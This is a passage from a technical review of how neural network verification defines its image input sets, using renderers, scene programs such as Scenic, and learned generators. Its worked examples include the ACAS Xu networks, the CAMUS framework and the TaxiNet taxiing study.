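# Renderers and Learned Generators as Sources of Input Sets for Neural Network Verification

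## Why a proof about images needs a source of images

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Unlike testing, it covers inputs that nobody has tried. Such proofs matter most for networks that steer aircraft or brake cars, and many of those networks take camera images as input. To prove something about such a network, researchers must first specify which images the proof covers. They cannot write that set down pixel by pixel, so they use a program to produce it. The program can be a renderer, which uses stated rules of geometry and light to compute an image from quantities such as camera position and sun angle, or a learned generator, a second neural network trained on examples to produce images.

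Verifying a neural network $f$ means determining whether $f(x)$ satisfies some property for every $x$ in an input set $X$. Most of the effort in the field has gone into $f$. For the networks that researchers verified first, $X$ was easy to specify.

### A box of readings, and a set nobody can write down

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, that aircraft's bearing and heading, and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced a verification program of the same name, lists ten properties of these networks. One of them covers the case where the other aircraft is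 straight ahead and approaching. Its input set is a box: distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, bearing within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, relative heading at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), own speed at least 980 feet per second and the other aircraft's at least 960. The property holds if "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score anywhere in that box. The program proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies. The proof is useful largely because a pilot could read the five ranges and object to any of them.

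*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) sets out to verify a controller that steers an aircraft using camera images. Each image is grey and measures 8 by 16 pixels, so the controller takes 128 numbers as input instead of five. A box in 128 dimensions is no harder to write than a box in five, since we can let every pixel range from black to white. But nearly every image in that box is static, which has no correct steering angle. The paper describes the set that matters as "all images in pixel space that look like a runway", and there is no formula for that set.

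A rule that identifies the pedestrians in an image from its pixels can hardly be written by hand, as *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) explains. To state that a car avoids every pedestrian in an image $x$, one has to know whether $x$ contains pedestrians and where they are. A rule that extracted this from the pixels without error would already be a perfect perception system, and the network would be unnecessary.

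### Why a ball around a photograph will not do

Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by starting from one photograph $x_0$ and allowing small changes to it. The input set is then a ball, most often $\{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$, in which no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The property to prove, called local robustness, is that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball. These balls are small. Among the results that Girard-Satabin and colleagues review, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for handwritten digits and 0.006 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, 0.006 is about one and a half steps.

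Suppose the camera turns slightly, so that a white line on dark asphalt shifts one pixel to the left. The pixels along the line's edges switch between dark and white, which is almost the full range. A ball of radius 0.1 around the original image excludes the new one. A ball large enough to include it has a radius near 1 and also contains nearly every other image, including static. If a cloud instead darkens every pixel by 0.2, a ball of radius 0.2 contains the darker image, but also every pattern in which each pixel goes up or down by 0.2 independently of its neighbours. A proof over all of those patterns can fail because of images no camera would record.

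The first of these failures has been measured. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the altered images fell within the usual balls around their originals. Light, weather and motion blur change pixels together, so *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) argues that independent pixel changes are the wrong mathematical description of them. A change that is small by pixel distance can also alter what a person takes the picture to show, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges. Work summarised in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found that networks robust to pixel changes need not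 be robust to spatial ones. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (May 2026) still described robustness to camera motion as an open problem.

Even if balls had the right shape, proving that a network's answer stays the same throughout a ball would not prove that the answer is correct, as Yang and Rinard (2019) observe in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*. Only the photograph at the centre has a label that a person supplied, and a network that gives the same wrong answer for every image in the ball would pass.

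### Putting a map in front of the network

The remedy is to stop describing images and describe scenes. Let $s$ be a list of scene parameters, quantities with a physical meaning such as where the camera is and which way it points. Let $g$ be a map that turns $s$ into an image, and let $S$ be the range of scenes of interest. The property to prove is then

$$\forall s \in S:\ \Phi\big(s,\ f(g(s))\big).$$

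The input set is $g(S)$, every image the map can produce from $S$. A person only has to write down $S$, which is a box of metres and degrees much like the one for ACAS Xu. The verifier treats $g$ followed by $f$ as one function with few inputs.

The scene parameters are also the first argument of $\Phi$, which answers the objection about labels. If we place the camera three metres left of the centreline, we know that the correct output for the resulting image is three metres left. Yang and Rinard based their definition of correctness on this. They specify a state space, an "observation process" that gives the images obtainable from each state, and a function $\lambda(s)$ that gives the quantity the network should predict. The network is correct if its output is within a set tolerance of $\lambda(s)$ for every state $s$ and every image obtainable from $s$.

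Yang and Rinard's definition covers the case where two different states give the same image. They count both values of $\lambda$ as possible truths for that image and measure the network's error against the one further from its output. If two positions two metres apart look identical, no network can come within less than one metre of both, so the proved error bound will be at least one metre. This is the right outcome for a safety argument, because the camera image cannot distinguish the two positions.

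The formula does not depend on what kind of generator $g$ is. Yang and Rinard used explicit camera geometry. In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) proved a property of the same form using a trained decoder network as $g$. They describe the result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder". The same qualification applies to a proof that uses a renderer, because it covers only the images that renderer can produce.

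### The CAMUS proposal

Girard-Satabin and colleagues, at the French institutes CEA List and Inria, made the general case for putting an existing simulator inside the proof. They called their framework CAMUS, for "Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators". A simulator is a renderer together with a model of how the scene changes over time, and carmakers already use simulators to train and test their systems. To draw a pedestrian, a simulator needs the pedestrian's position as an input. An image of a pedestrian can therefore be defined as one the simulator draws when its settings call for a pedestrian, whereas nobody could write such a definition for photographs. Girard-Satabin and colleagues concede that this characterisation is simplistic, and they expect $s$, the list of settings, to be long, with "thousands or millions of variables" for a realistic simulator.

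They then split the driving network in two. A perception module $p$ takes the image and recovers the scene, and a reasoning module $r$ takes the recovered scene and chooses an action. Ideally perception undoes rendering exactly, so that $p(g(s)) = s$ for every $s$. Since exact recovery is too much to ask, they relax it to

$$\forall s \in S:\ \|s - p(g(s))\| \le \varepsilon,$$

and they let the user leave out parameters that do not matter for driving, such as image noise or decoration. The attraction of the split is that one proof about $p$ can serve in every country, while $r$ gets a new proof wherever the traffic rules differ. The second proof is also the easier one, because $r$ works on a short list of quantities and not on pixels.

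They acknowledge that a single network trained from image to steering command often performs better than the split design. They compare the split to coding rules in safety-critical software, where programmers give up some freedom so that others can check the result. The tolerance also means that $r$ may not receive the true scene, so the proof about $r$ has to hold for every scene within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Otherwise, the two proofs cannot be combined.

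Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that $g$ need not be one-to-one for the tolerance form to make sense. This is strictly true but omits a weaker requirement: two scenes $s$ and $s'$ that give the same image can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, because $p$ returns the same answer for both and that answer must lie within $\varepsilon$ of each. If fog or low resolution makes scenes more than $2\varepsilon$ apart give the same image, the property is false for every possible $p$, so training cannot fix it.

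The 2019 preprint described a toy experiment, and the 2020 conference version, *CAMUS*, reported its results. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues trained small networks on black-and-white images of $N$ by $N$ pixels. A Python script acts as the simulator and places one-pixel obstacles. If any obstacle lies in the bottom half of the image, the network should output "change direction". A translation tool they wrote turns the network into a logical formula, and four general-purpose solvers then search for a counterexample, which is an image with an obstacle in the bottom half for which the network does not output "change direction". The solver z3 proved that no counterexample exists for all three sizes tested, taking 0.04 seconds for $N = 3$, 30.2 seconds for $N = 5$ and 434 seconds for $N = 7$. CVC4 solved the two smaller sizes but exceeded the one-hour limit on the third. The other two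 solvers solved none of the three.

These results show little more than that the translation works. They cover only missed obstacles, and a network that always sounded the alarm would pass that test. The paper also poses the question of false alarms but gives no runtimes for it. For $N = 3$, the training and test images together number 512, which is every possible image. For $N = 7$, the paper gives the total number of possible samples as 19,650, exactly the number of images with three obstacles or fewer, and a computer can run a tiny network on all of those one by one in far less than 434 seconds. But the formula requires only that each pixel be 0 or 1, which admits $2^{49}$ images, too many to test.

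That constraint also lets the formula omit the script $g$, because "each pixel is 0 or 1" describes this toy's output well enough. No constraint that simple describes the output of a driving simulator. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call describing the simulator's procedures precisely "a key problem that we plan to address later", and suggest a dedicated modelling language as one possible answer. CAMUS supplies the statement to prove but leaves open how to carry a proof through a real $g$.

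### What a verifier does with the composed property

Solvers like z3 analyze the network exactly, but the computation they need grows steeply with its size, as the toy runtimes suggest. Most tools for larger networks compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. The most common method is bound propagation, which goes through the network one operation at a time and computes limits that the values at each step cannot exceed.

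For example, suppose a small network has one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and two units, which compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. The output is their sum, which equals $|x|$ and never exceeds 1. Bound propagation finds that each unit lies between 0 and 1, and concludes that the sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method does not account for the fact that the two units are never positive together. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5, even though this is true.

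Splitting the input range fixes this. On the half where $x \ge 0$, the second unit is exactly 0, so the sum is at most 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half. Both halves therefore pass the check, and together they cover the whole range. Verifiers split sets of scenes in the same way. They divide $S$ into cells, which are small boxes of states or scene parameters, and treat each cell separately. Suppose the true position in one cell lies between 2.0 and 2.2 metres, and the verifier bounds the network's output between 1.9 and 2.5. The error anywhere in that cell is then at most 0.5 metres, the larger of $2.5 - 2.0$ and $2.2 - 1.9$. In the scheme of Serrano and colleagues, each cell yields a proof, a counterexample, or no decision.

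Having few inputs matters in practice because the input space is divided into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of two state variables into 128 intervals gives 16,384 cells, which is manageable, but dividing each of 128 pixels into just two intervals would give $2^{128}$. The bounds must still pass through the image between $g$ and $f$, but the pixel space does not have to be divided into cells.

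For a vehicle, accuracy on single images is often not the final goal. What matters is where the vehicle ends up after many rounds of image, network, control action and motion. Closed-loop verification proves a property of that whole cycle. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one round, leaving aside a term for disturbances, as

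$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \big(F(s_t) + B\,u(h(s_t, \xi_t))\big)\,\delta.$$

Here $F$ describes the motion without control, $u$ is the controller, $B$ determines how the controller's action affects the motion, and $\delta$ is the length of a time step. The sensor is $h$, and $\xi$ is everything other than the state that affects its reading, such as lighting and weather. If the controller receives the state directly, then $h(s, \xi) = s$. Tools for this case include Verisig, POLAR and ReachNN, which *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) cites for propagating sets of states through the controller and the motion step by step. If $h$ is a camera, a source $g$ has to replace it because it has no closed-form description.

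To prove closed-loop safety, the verifier bounds the possible control actions for each cell and uses those bounds to find every cell the vehicle might enter next. It marks the unsafe cells, then repeatedly marks any cell from which the vehicle might enter a marked one, until there are no more to mark. Unmarked cells are safe, but marked ones are undecided because the over-approximation may have added a transition that the real vehicle never makes. Each step also starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so errors that are harmless for a single image can accumulate over a long run.

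### The running example: taxiing by camera

Katz and colleagues applied this to a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport at 5 metres per second. The state consists of the crosstrack position $y$, which is the distance in metres to one side of the centreline, and the heading error $\theta$, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. The images come from a camera on the right wing in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Preprocessing crops each image, converts it to grey, reduces it to 8 by 16 pixels and shifts the pixel values so that their average is 0.5. This shift removes almost all the effect of a uniform change in brightness before the image reaches the network.

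The network returns estimates $\hat y$ and $\hat\theta$. A fixed rule turns them into a steering angle,

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat y - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

and the aircraft moves according to

$$y \leftarrow y + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \tfrac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi,$$

where $v$ is the speed and $L$, also 5 metres, is the distance between front and back wheels. Taking the angles in degrees, an aircraft 5 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead gets a steering angle of 3.7 degrees back towards the middle, and its heading begins to turn at about 3.7 degrees per second. An error of one metre in $\hat y$ shifts the steering by 0.74 degrees.

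The proof must show that the aircraft stays on the runway, whose edges lie 10 metres either side of the centre, and that it moves towards the centre. Neither property requires every estimate to be accurate, as long as the errors never add up to take the aircraft off the runway. The example still lacks $g$. X-Plane can draw any single view, but Katz and colleagues needed a map that a verifier could analyse, so they trained a generator as a surrogate for the camera during the proof. The state does not include how far along the runway the aircraft has rolled, which determines whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Each state therefore corresponds to a set of images, and $g$ needs some further input to produce them all.

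Any result obtained this way leaves two questions, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether the proof holds for $g$, which requires that the bounds are sound, the cells cover $S$, and the proof uses the same $g$ that was described. Mathematics and careful computing can settle that. The second is whether $g$ matches the camera. For the guarantee to carry over in full, every image the real camera could record in state $s$ must be among those that $g$ produces for that same $s$. It is not enough for $g$ to produce the image for a different state in $S$, because the proof would then check it against the correct answer for that other state. On a benchmark for emergency braking, Akinwande and colleagues settled the first question for all 10,000 cells of the state space with one learned generator. They write of their own surrogates that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate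 to the camera it replaces".

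## Describing the input set with scene parameters and a program

When the input set comes from a renderer, its description consists of a text listing the scene parameters and their allowed values, and the program that turns those values into pixels. Most people could read the text in a minute, but the program may be an entire game engine, and it determines everything about the images that the text doesn't specify.

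### From scene to pixels

A renderer starts from geometry, a collection of surfaces with positions in metres. A runway can be one flat rectangle with thin rectangles on top for the painted lines. Each surface has a material, which determines how much light of each colour it reflects and in which directions (dry asphalt scatters light evenly, wet asphalt much less evenly). Lights have a direction, a colour and a strength. The camera has a position, an orientation and a field of view.

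The program first rewrites every point in coordinates measured from the camera: $X$ to the right, $Y$ down and $Z$ straight ahead. Projection then gives the point's place in the image,

$$u = \ell\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = \ell\,\frac{Y}{Z},$$

where $\ell$ is the focal length in pixels. Suppose $\ell$ is 500 and the aircraft moves one metre to the left. A paint mark 10 metres ahead then moves 50 pixels to the right in the image, while a mark 100 metres ahead moves only 5. The centreline changes its slant, and a taxiing network can read its position from that.

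Several surfaces can project to the same pixel, so the renderer works out which one is nearest and keeps that one. This is the visibility step. It is awkward for proofs, because a pixel jumps from one colour to another when an edge crosses it. Shading then computes the colour. For a matt surface, a common rule is

$$c = a\,\big(A + V L \max(0, \cos\alpha)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the share of light the surface reflects, $A$ is the diffuse light from the sky, $L$ is the strength of the sun, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the sun's direction and the line perpendicular to the surface. $V$ is 1 if sunlight reaches the point and 0 if something blocks it. A flat runway is dim at sunrise because $\cos\alpha$ is near zero, while the patch under a wing is dim even at noon because $V$ is zero.

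The program applies sensor effects last. It may simulate lens blur, exposure and electronic noise, and it rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels. Every number used in any stage is either a scene parameter with a range or a constant that somebody chose.

### Three ways to write the set down

The simplest description fixes parts of the scene, such as the runway and camera, and gives ranges for a few numbers, such as a distance of at most 8 metres from the centreline. The set of scenes is then a box, which a verifier can divide directly into cells.

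A parametric object model also lets the objects vary. A pedestrian model might take height, limb angles and clothing colour as inputs. Independent ranges would allow a child's legs under an adult's torso, so the author has to add constraints that tie the parameters together. The model's inputs also determine what counts as a pedestrian. If none of them describes a wheelchair or an umbrella, the set contains neither, however wide the ranges are.

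A procedural generator builds whole scenes by rules. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) describes the one in MetaDrive, a lightweight open-source driving simulator. It joins blocks such as straights, curves, roundabouts and T-junctions into a road network, and each block has its own parameters, such as length or radius of curvature. Scenes with more blocks have more parameters, so the set of possible parameter values is a collection of boxes of different dimensions. Users normally select a scene by a random seed. Seeds are convenient for testing but nearly useless as descriptions, since seeds 12 and 13 can give unrelated roads and a reader can't tell from either number what the road looks like. A proof would need the choices behind the seed as explicit parameters.

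Scenario languages let an author write such rules in readable form. Scenic is one of them. Each run of a Scenic program draws one scene at random from those its rules allow. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used it to describe taxiing conditions for the flight simulator X-Plane. Their main program, put into words, goes like this:

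- Pick a time between 6 am and 6 pm.
- With probability 2/3, keep it dry and pick any of six cloud types, from clear to stormy. Otherwise, set the rain between 25% and 100% and pick only from cloud types that go with rain.
- Place the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 metres down the runway, turned by at most 30 degrees.

The program allows a dry noon under storm clouds with the aircraft 7 metres off the centreline. It excludes rain from a clear sky, rain at 10% and anything after dark, and a reader can find the rule behind each exclusion. It also excludes a second aircraft on the runway, not through a rule but because it never places one there.

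A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. The natural choice of input set for a proof is every scene the program could draw. Changing the chance of dry weather from 2/3 to 1/10 would then not affect the proof, though it would change the tests a great deal. For the taxiing program, the set consists of one box of times and aircraft positions for each dry cloud type, and one box with an added rain dimension for each rainy type. Other Scenic programs are harder to convert because Scenic enforces constraints by drawing a scene and discarding it if it breaks one. That is enough for sampling, but a verifier needs each constraint as a formula so that it can exclude whole regions.

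### What a search of the set found

Fremont and colleagues studied TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system from Boeing. Like the taxiing system described earlier, it has a network that reads the camera image and a handwritten controller that steers. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many test runs started further out, Fremont and colleagues relaxed this to require that the aircraft come within that distance in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

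The tests used VerifAI, a toolkit that picks values for the parameters, has the simulator run the scene, and scores the result. The score $\rho$ is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it does not. For the stricter version, it is 1.5 metres minus the largest distance from the centreline during the run. The score gives the search a measure of how close a run came to failing, which a pass or fail result would not. VerifAI stores the parameters and score of every run in a table.

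The experiments varied six parameters: the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. Boeing supplied the network, TaxiNet, without revealing its training images, so the Berkeley members of the team did not know where to look for gaps. They later learned the training details, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. In over 4,000 random runs, this copy met the requirement 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

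Plotting the score against each parameter revealed two of the causes of failure. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres down the runway, with scores near $-30$, which means the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and the centreline and edge markings disappear there in the simulated images.

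A third failure was harder to explain. TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, although the images were bright and it did very well at noon. The team noticed in the images that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test the shadow's effect, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds, and varied only the time of day, running everything once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations vanished. This experiment would be nearly impossible with real photographs, because nobody can remove a shadow without changing the sunlight.

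They also reran the failures they had found, replacing the network's estimates with the true position and heading from the simulator. Every run then met the requirement, which showed that the fault was in the network and not the controller.

For retraining, the team drew new images from the Scenic program, keeping the training set the same size.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
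|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Draws spread evenly over the ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra draws near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The first retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the crossing remained difficult. The last network rarely left the runway there, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. Adding more images of a known failure could also make a network worse. When the team trained the 82% network further with 20% more images, all from the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%.

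Despite the word "formal" in its title, the study searches for failures and proves nothing about scenes it did not run. Its 4,000 runs cover six parameters about as densely as a grid with four values of each. The crossing took up 7.5% of the starting positions, so random runs were almost certain to hit it. If a failure instead required a particular 1% of the range in each of three parameters at once, it would occur in one scene in a million, and 4,000 random runs would have a 0.4% chance of finding it. Random runs can support a statistical estimate of how often failures occur, but they cannot show that a region contains none. The study does show how useful named parameters are once a failure is found.

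### What a reader can and cannot check

Somebody has to approve the Scenic program if it serves as the specification. It gives positions in metres and the heading in degrees, so a pilot can judge whether 30 degrees is more than an aircraft would ever need to recover from. A reviewer can dispute the rule connecting rain and clouds. The aircraft position and heading that the program specifies also serve as the labels.

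The rain parameter is less satisfactory because it is a percentage, with no indication of what 100% means in millimetres per hour. Fremont and colleagues chose 25% as the lower limit because X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below roughly that value. They learned this by looking at images, since the parameter list did not indicate it. Somebody who read "rain from 0% to 100%" would have wrongly assumed that the set contained drizzle.

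The renderer is much harder to examine than the list of scene parameters. X-Plane is commercial and closed-source. A driving simulator may also load thousands of models and textures made by artists, and no reviewer will check each one for errors such as a misplaced lane marking. Engines built for speed approximate how light travels, for instance by computing shadows at limited resolution or by replacing light that bounces between surfaces with a constant. X-Plane determined how the shadow that confused TaxiNet looked, since the Scenic program does not specify how to draw shadows.

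Even the scene can differ from its description. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine, lets the user request a number of pedestrians and vehicles, but it may fail to place some of them. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA does not record how many it placed, and by default it leaves many other internal variables out of its logs. A specification of fifty pedestrians may therefore cover scenes with fewer.

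### Simulators with faults of their own

Simulators contain ordinary software bugs. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a tool that searches for failures in driving software, found 34 bugs. Three were critical bugs in CARLA, the simulator it used to test that software.

*ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests CARLA's collision detector, which many driving tests use to decide whether a run failed. It independently compares the three-dimensional boxes around the car and the other object, and flags a missed collision if the boxes overlap by more than a threshold but the detector reports nothing. The search starts from collisions that the detector does report and changes the angle, speed and distance in small steps. In 36 hours it found 473 missed collisions of 10 types in CARLA 0.9.13, including a car's corner hitting a bicycle's rear wheel and knocking the bicycle over. Overlapping boxes do not always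 mean contact, but CARLA's developers confirmed the findings.

Fu and colleagues deliberately searched near known collisions, so the count of 473 is not a failure rate. It also matters less for some proofs than for others. A proof about a single image takes its label directly from the scene parameters, without using the detector. A closed-loop proof can compute collisions from positions, much as Fu and colleagues' own check does. The risk is greatest for anyone who defines safety by the simulator's output.

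The other measured problem is repeatability. The notation $g(s)$ implies that the same parameters always give the same image. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) reran identical tests in five set-ups using CARLA and another simulator, BeamNG. Depending on the set-up and the requirement, between 1% and 74% of tests passed on one run and failed on another. In one CARLA test, the car avoided a cyclist on the first run and hit the cyclist on the second. In another, the car drove normally on one run, but on a later run it left the road, crossed a parking lot and crashed into a building. Repeating each test and keeping the worst result revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than single runs did, so a search that runs each scene only once can miss many failures.

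Later work gives similar figures for CARLA. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that over 31% of scenarios could change their outcome between runs. In a follow-up study, Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 standard scenarios ten times each in CARLA 0.9.15, and 96 (43.6%) gave different results. In MetaDrive, 3 in 1,000 did. The driving systems and scenarios differed, so these figures do not allow a fair comparison of the two simulators, but the MetaDrive result shows that a simulator can be almost fully repeatable.

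They also compared the recorded sensor data and driving commands step by step. In CARLA, the average similarity between two runs of the same scenario fell below 10% within 12 simulated seconds. Small differences at each step can produce a figure this low, because the measure multiplies the similarities of all steps together. At 20 steps per second, 12 seconds give 240 observations and 240 commands. If each matched to 99.5%, the product would be about 9%.

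A more troubling result for a proof about images is that, in 217 of the 220 scenarios, the two runs of the same stated scene first differed within the first three observations. Osikowicz and colleagues attribute this to how CARLA sets up a scenario. The difference may not be in the camera image, because each observation also includes laser-scanner, speed and position readings.

Suspected causes of variation between simulator runs include parallel tasks that finish in varying order, rounding errors, and code that depends on the computer's clock instead of simulated time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations and enhancements to the rendered images. Fixing the random seed removes only the variation that the designers intended. To cover the rest, a proof would have to treat it as another input with a known range, but nobody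 knows that range. The alternative is to use a renderer small enough to have no such variation, which is one reason existing proofs do not use CARLA.

Using two simulators is another partial remedy. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that results also differ between simulators, and describes a method that prioritizes tests on which two simulators agree. Girard-Satabin and colleagues had proposed something similar for proofs. Simulators have different parameter lists, but the few quantities that matter, such as the number and positions of pedestrians, appear in all of them, so one can state the same property for each simulator and prove it separately. This would catch a bug in one of the two simulators, but not anything that both leave out.

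### Parameters that nobody listed

A scene program deliberately varies only the parameters it lists. The taxiing program has no entry for snow, dirt on the lens, a bent camera mount or the date. The date matters because it affects the sun's position at 2 pm, and so where the aircraft's shadow falls. A proof over this program's scenes would cover only a clean lens, for example, and would include no warning about this or the other omissions.

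Sometimes the omission is deliberate. Fremont and colleagues at first included a tyre mark on the runway, with parameters for its position and appearance, but dropped it when experiments showed that it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. This was sensible for their purpose but would be riskier for a proof, because a retrained network may respond to tyre marks even if its predecessor did not, and the shorter parameter list would still look complete.

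Readers can at least spot omissions in the list. An airport engineer who reads six parameters and finds no snow among them can object without knowing anything about neural networks or rendering. But readers will only notice the absence of conditions they think to look for. The simulator can help them think of more. X-Plane stores its state, from aircraft positions to weather, as named values, and Fremont and colleagues made all of them available to Scenic. Anyone publishing a proof could include that longer list, with the constant used for each value, and a reviewer could go through it line by line.

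## Describing the input set with the latent variables of a trained network

Unlike a scene program, a learned generator takes its variation from example images, so nobody has to list the causes of that variation. But the input set is then described by network weights and ranges of latent variables, which a pilot cannot object to as they could to a range of metres or degrees.

### From latent variables to images

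A generator computes an image $g(s, z)$ from a state $s$, such as a position on the runway, and a list $z$ of latent variables. Some generators take no state and have only $z$. To define an input set, we choose a range $S$ of states and a range $Z$ of latent variables, and take every image that results:

$$X = \{\,g(s,z) : s \in S,\ z \in Z\,\}.$$

The property then has to hold for every $s$ in $S$ combined with every $z$ in $Z$. The set is exactly defined, even if nobody knows what its images look like. A generator is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so, unlike with CARLA, anyone who has the weights can compute the same image for a given $s$ and $z$ every time, apart from rounding.

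$Z$ can be a box, a ball or a line segment. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses a box of ten latent variables, each between $-1$ and $1$, to account for lighting, road texture and surroundings that the state omits. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) starts from a real image, computes its latent variables $z_0$ with a second network, and lets chosen entries move by at most $\varepsilon$, which gives a ball around $z_0$. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) joins two latent points with a straight line. Along one such line, a person's head turns in the generated images, and the paper checks whether a baldness classifier's output stays the same.

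A small change in $z$ changes many pixels together, so a latent ball, unlike a pixel ball, can include images in which a white line has shifted sideways without also including images with random pixel noise.

### What training puts into the set

A deterministic decoder, the simplest kind of generator, has no latent variables and produces one image per state. Training adjusts its weights until the image computed from each labelled state resembles the example. Suppose that, for some state, half the examples show a freshly painted line and half show the line worn away. The usual training losses are smallest when each pixel is the average of the examples, so the decoder produces a half-faded line, and the input set contains neither of the two real cases.

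A conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE, adds latent variables for such differences. During training, an encoder network takes an image and its state and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent variable. A decoder, the only part the proof uses, is trained to rebuild the image from the state and a random draw from that distribution. The loss also includes a penalty, the KL divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from a reference distribution called the prior. A well-trained CVAE can therefore approximately rebuild most training images from latent values that are plausible under the prior.

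A conditional GAN (generative adversarial network) has no encoder. Training alternates between improving a discriminator, which distinguishes real images from generated ones, and changing the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Training never requires the generator to reproduce a particular photograph. The generator can end up producing only a few convincing kinds of image, which researchers call mode collapse. One of the taxiing generators that Katz and colleagues tried produced only views between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof over its images would not have covered views at a dash.

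All of these methods lower an average error, whereas a proof must hold for every image in the set. A kind of image that appears once in 10,000 examples hardly affects the average, so the generator may never learn it. The generator may also produce nonsense for latent values that training seldom draws. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) gives a function whose average error can be far below its worst-case error. In one instance, the error is zero except on an interval of width 0.0002, where it rises to 100. If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average error is below 0.01, but a proof over any range that includes the interval must account for the error of 100.

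### Where the latent range ends

Many generators draw their latent variables from a normal distribution during training. This distribution is unbounded, so a value of 50 is possible in principle, although it will never come up. If $Z$ included every possible value, the input set would contain images from regions of the latent space that were never sampled in training, and no finite number of bounded cells could cover $Z$. Whoever defines the input set therefore has to choose a limit for the latent variables.

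Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, avoid the choice by stating the property as a probability. They train one generator $G_c$ for each handwritten digit $c$ and require of the classifier $C$ that

$$P\big(C(G_c(z)) = c\big) \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

This needs no cut, but it permits mistakes on a share $\delta$ of the draws. A proof that permits none needs a bounded range.

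How much of the latent distribution a cut at a given radius keeps depends on the number of latent variables. With two, a ball of radius 3 contains about 99% of a standard normal distribution. With 128, a typical draw lies about 11.3 from the centre, and the same ball contains almost none of the distribution. Even a generator with bounded latent variables may need a cut. Katz and colleagues trained with latent values between $-1$ and $1$ but verified only the range from $-0.8$ to $0.8$, because images near the edge often had artefacts.

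### Learning the set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter keep the familiar starting point, a photograph $x$ with a known label, but replace the pixel ball around it with a set learned from data. Their training examples are pairs $(x, \tilde x)$ in which $\tilde x$ is a changed version of $x$, such as the same picture in fog. The generator takes $x$ and $z$ and computes a changed image. They call the result a perturbation set:

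$$S(x) = \{\,g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

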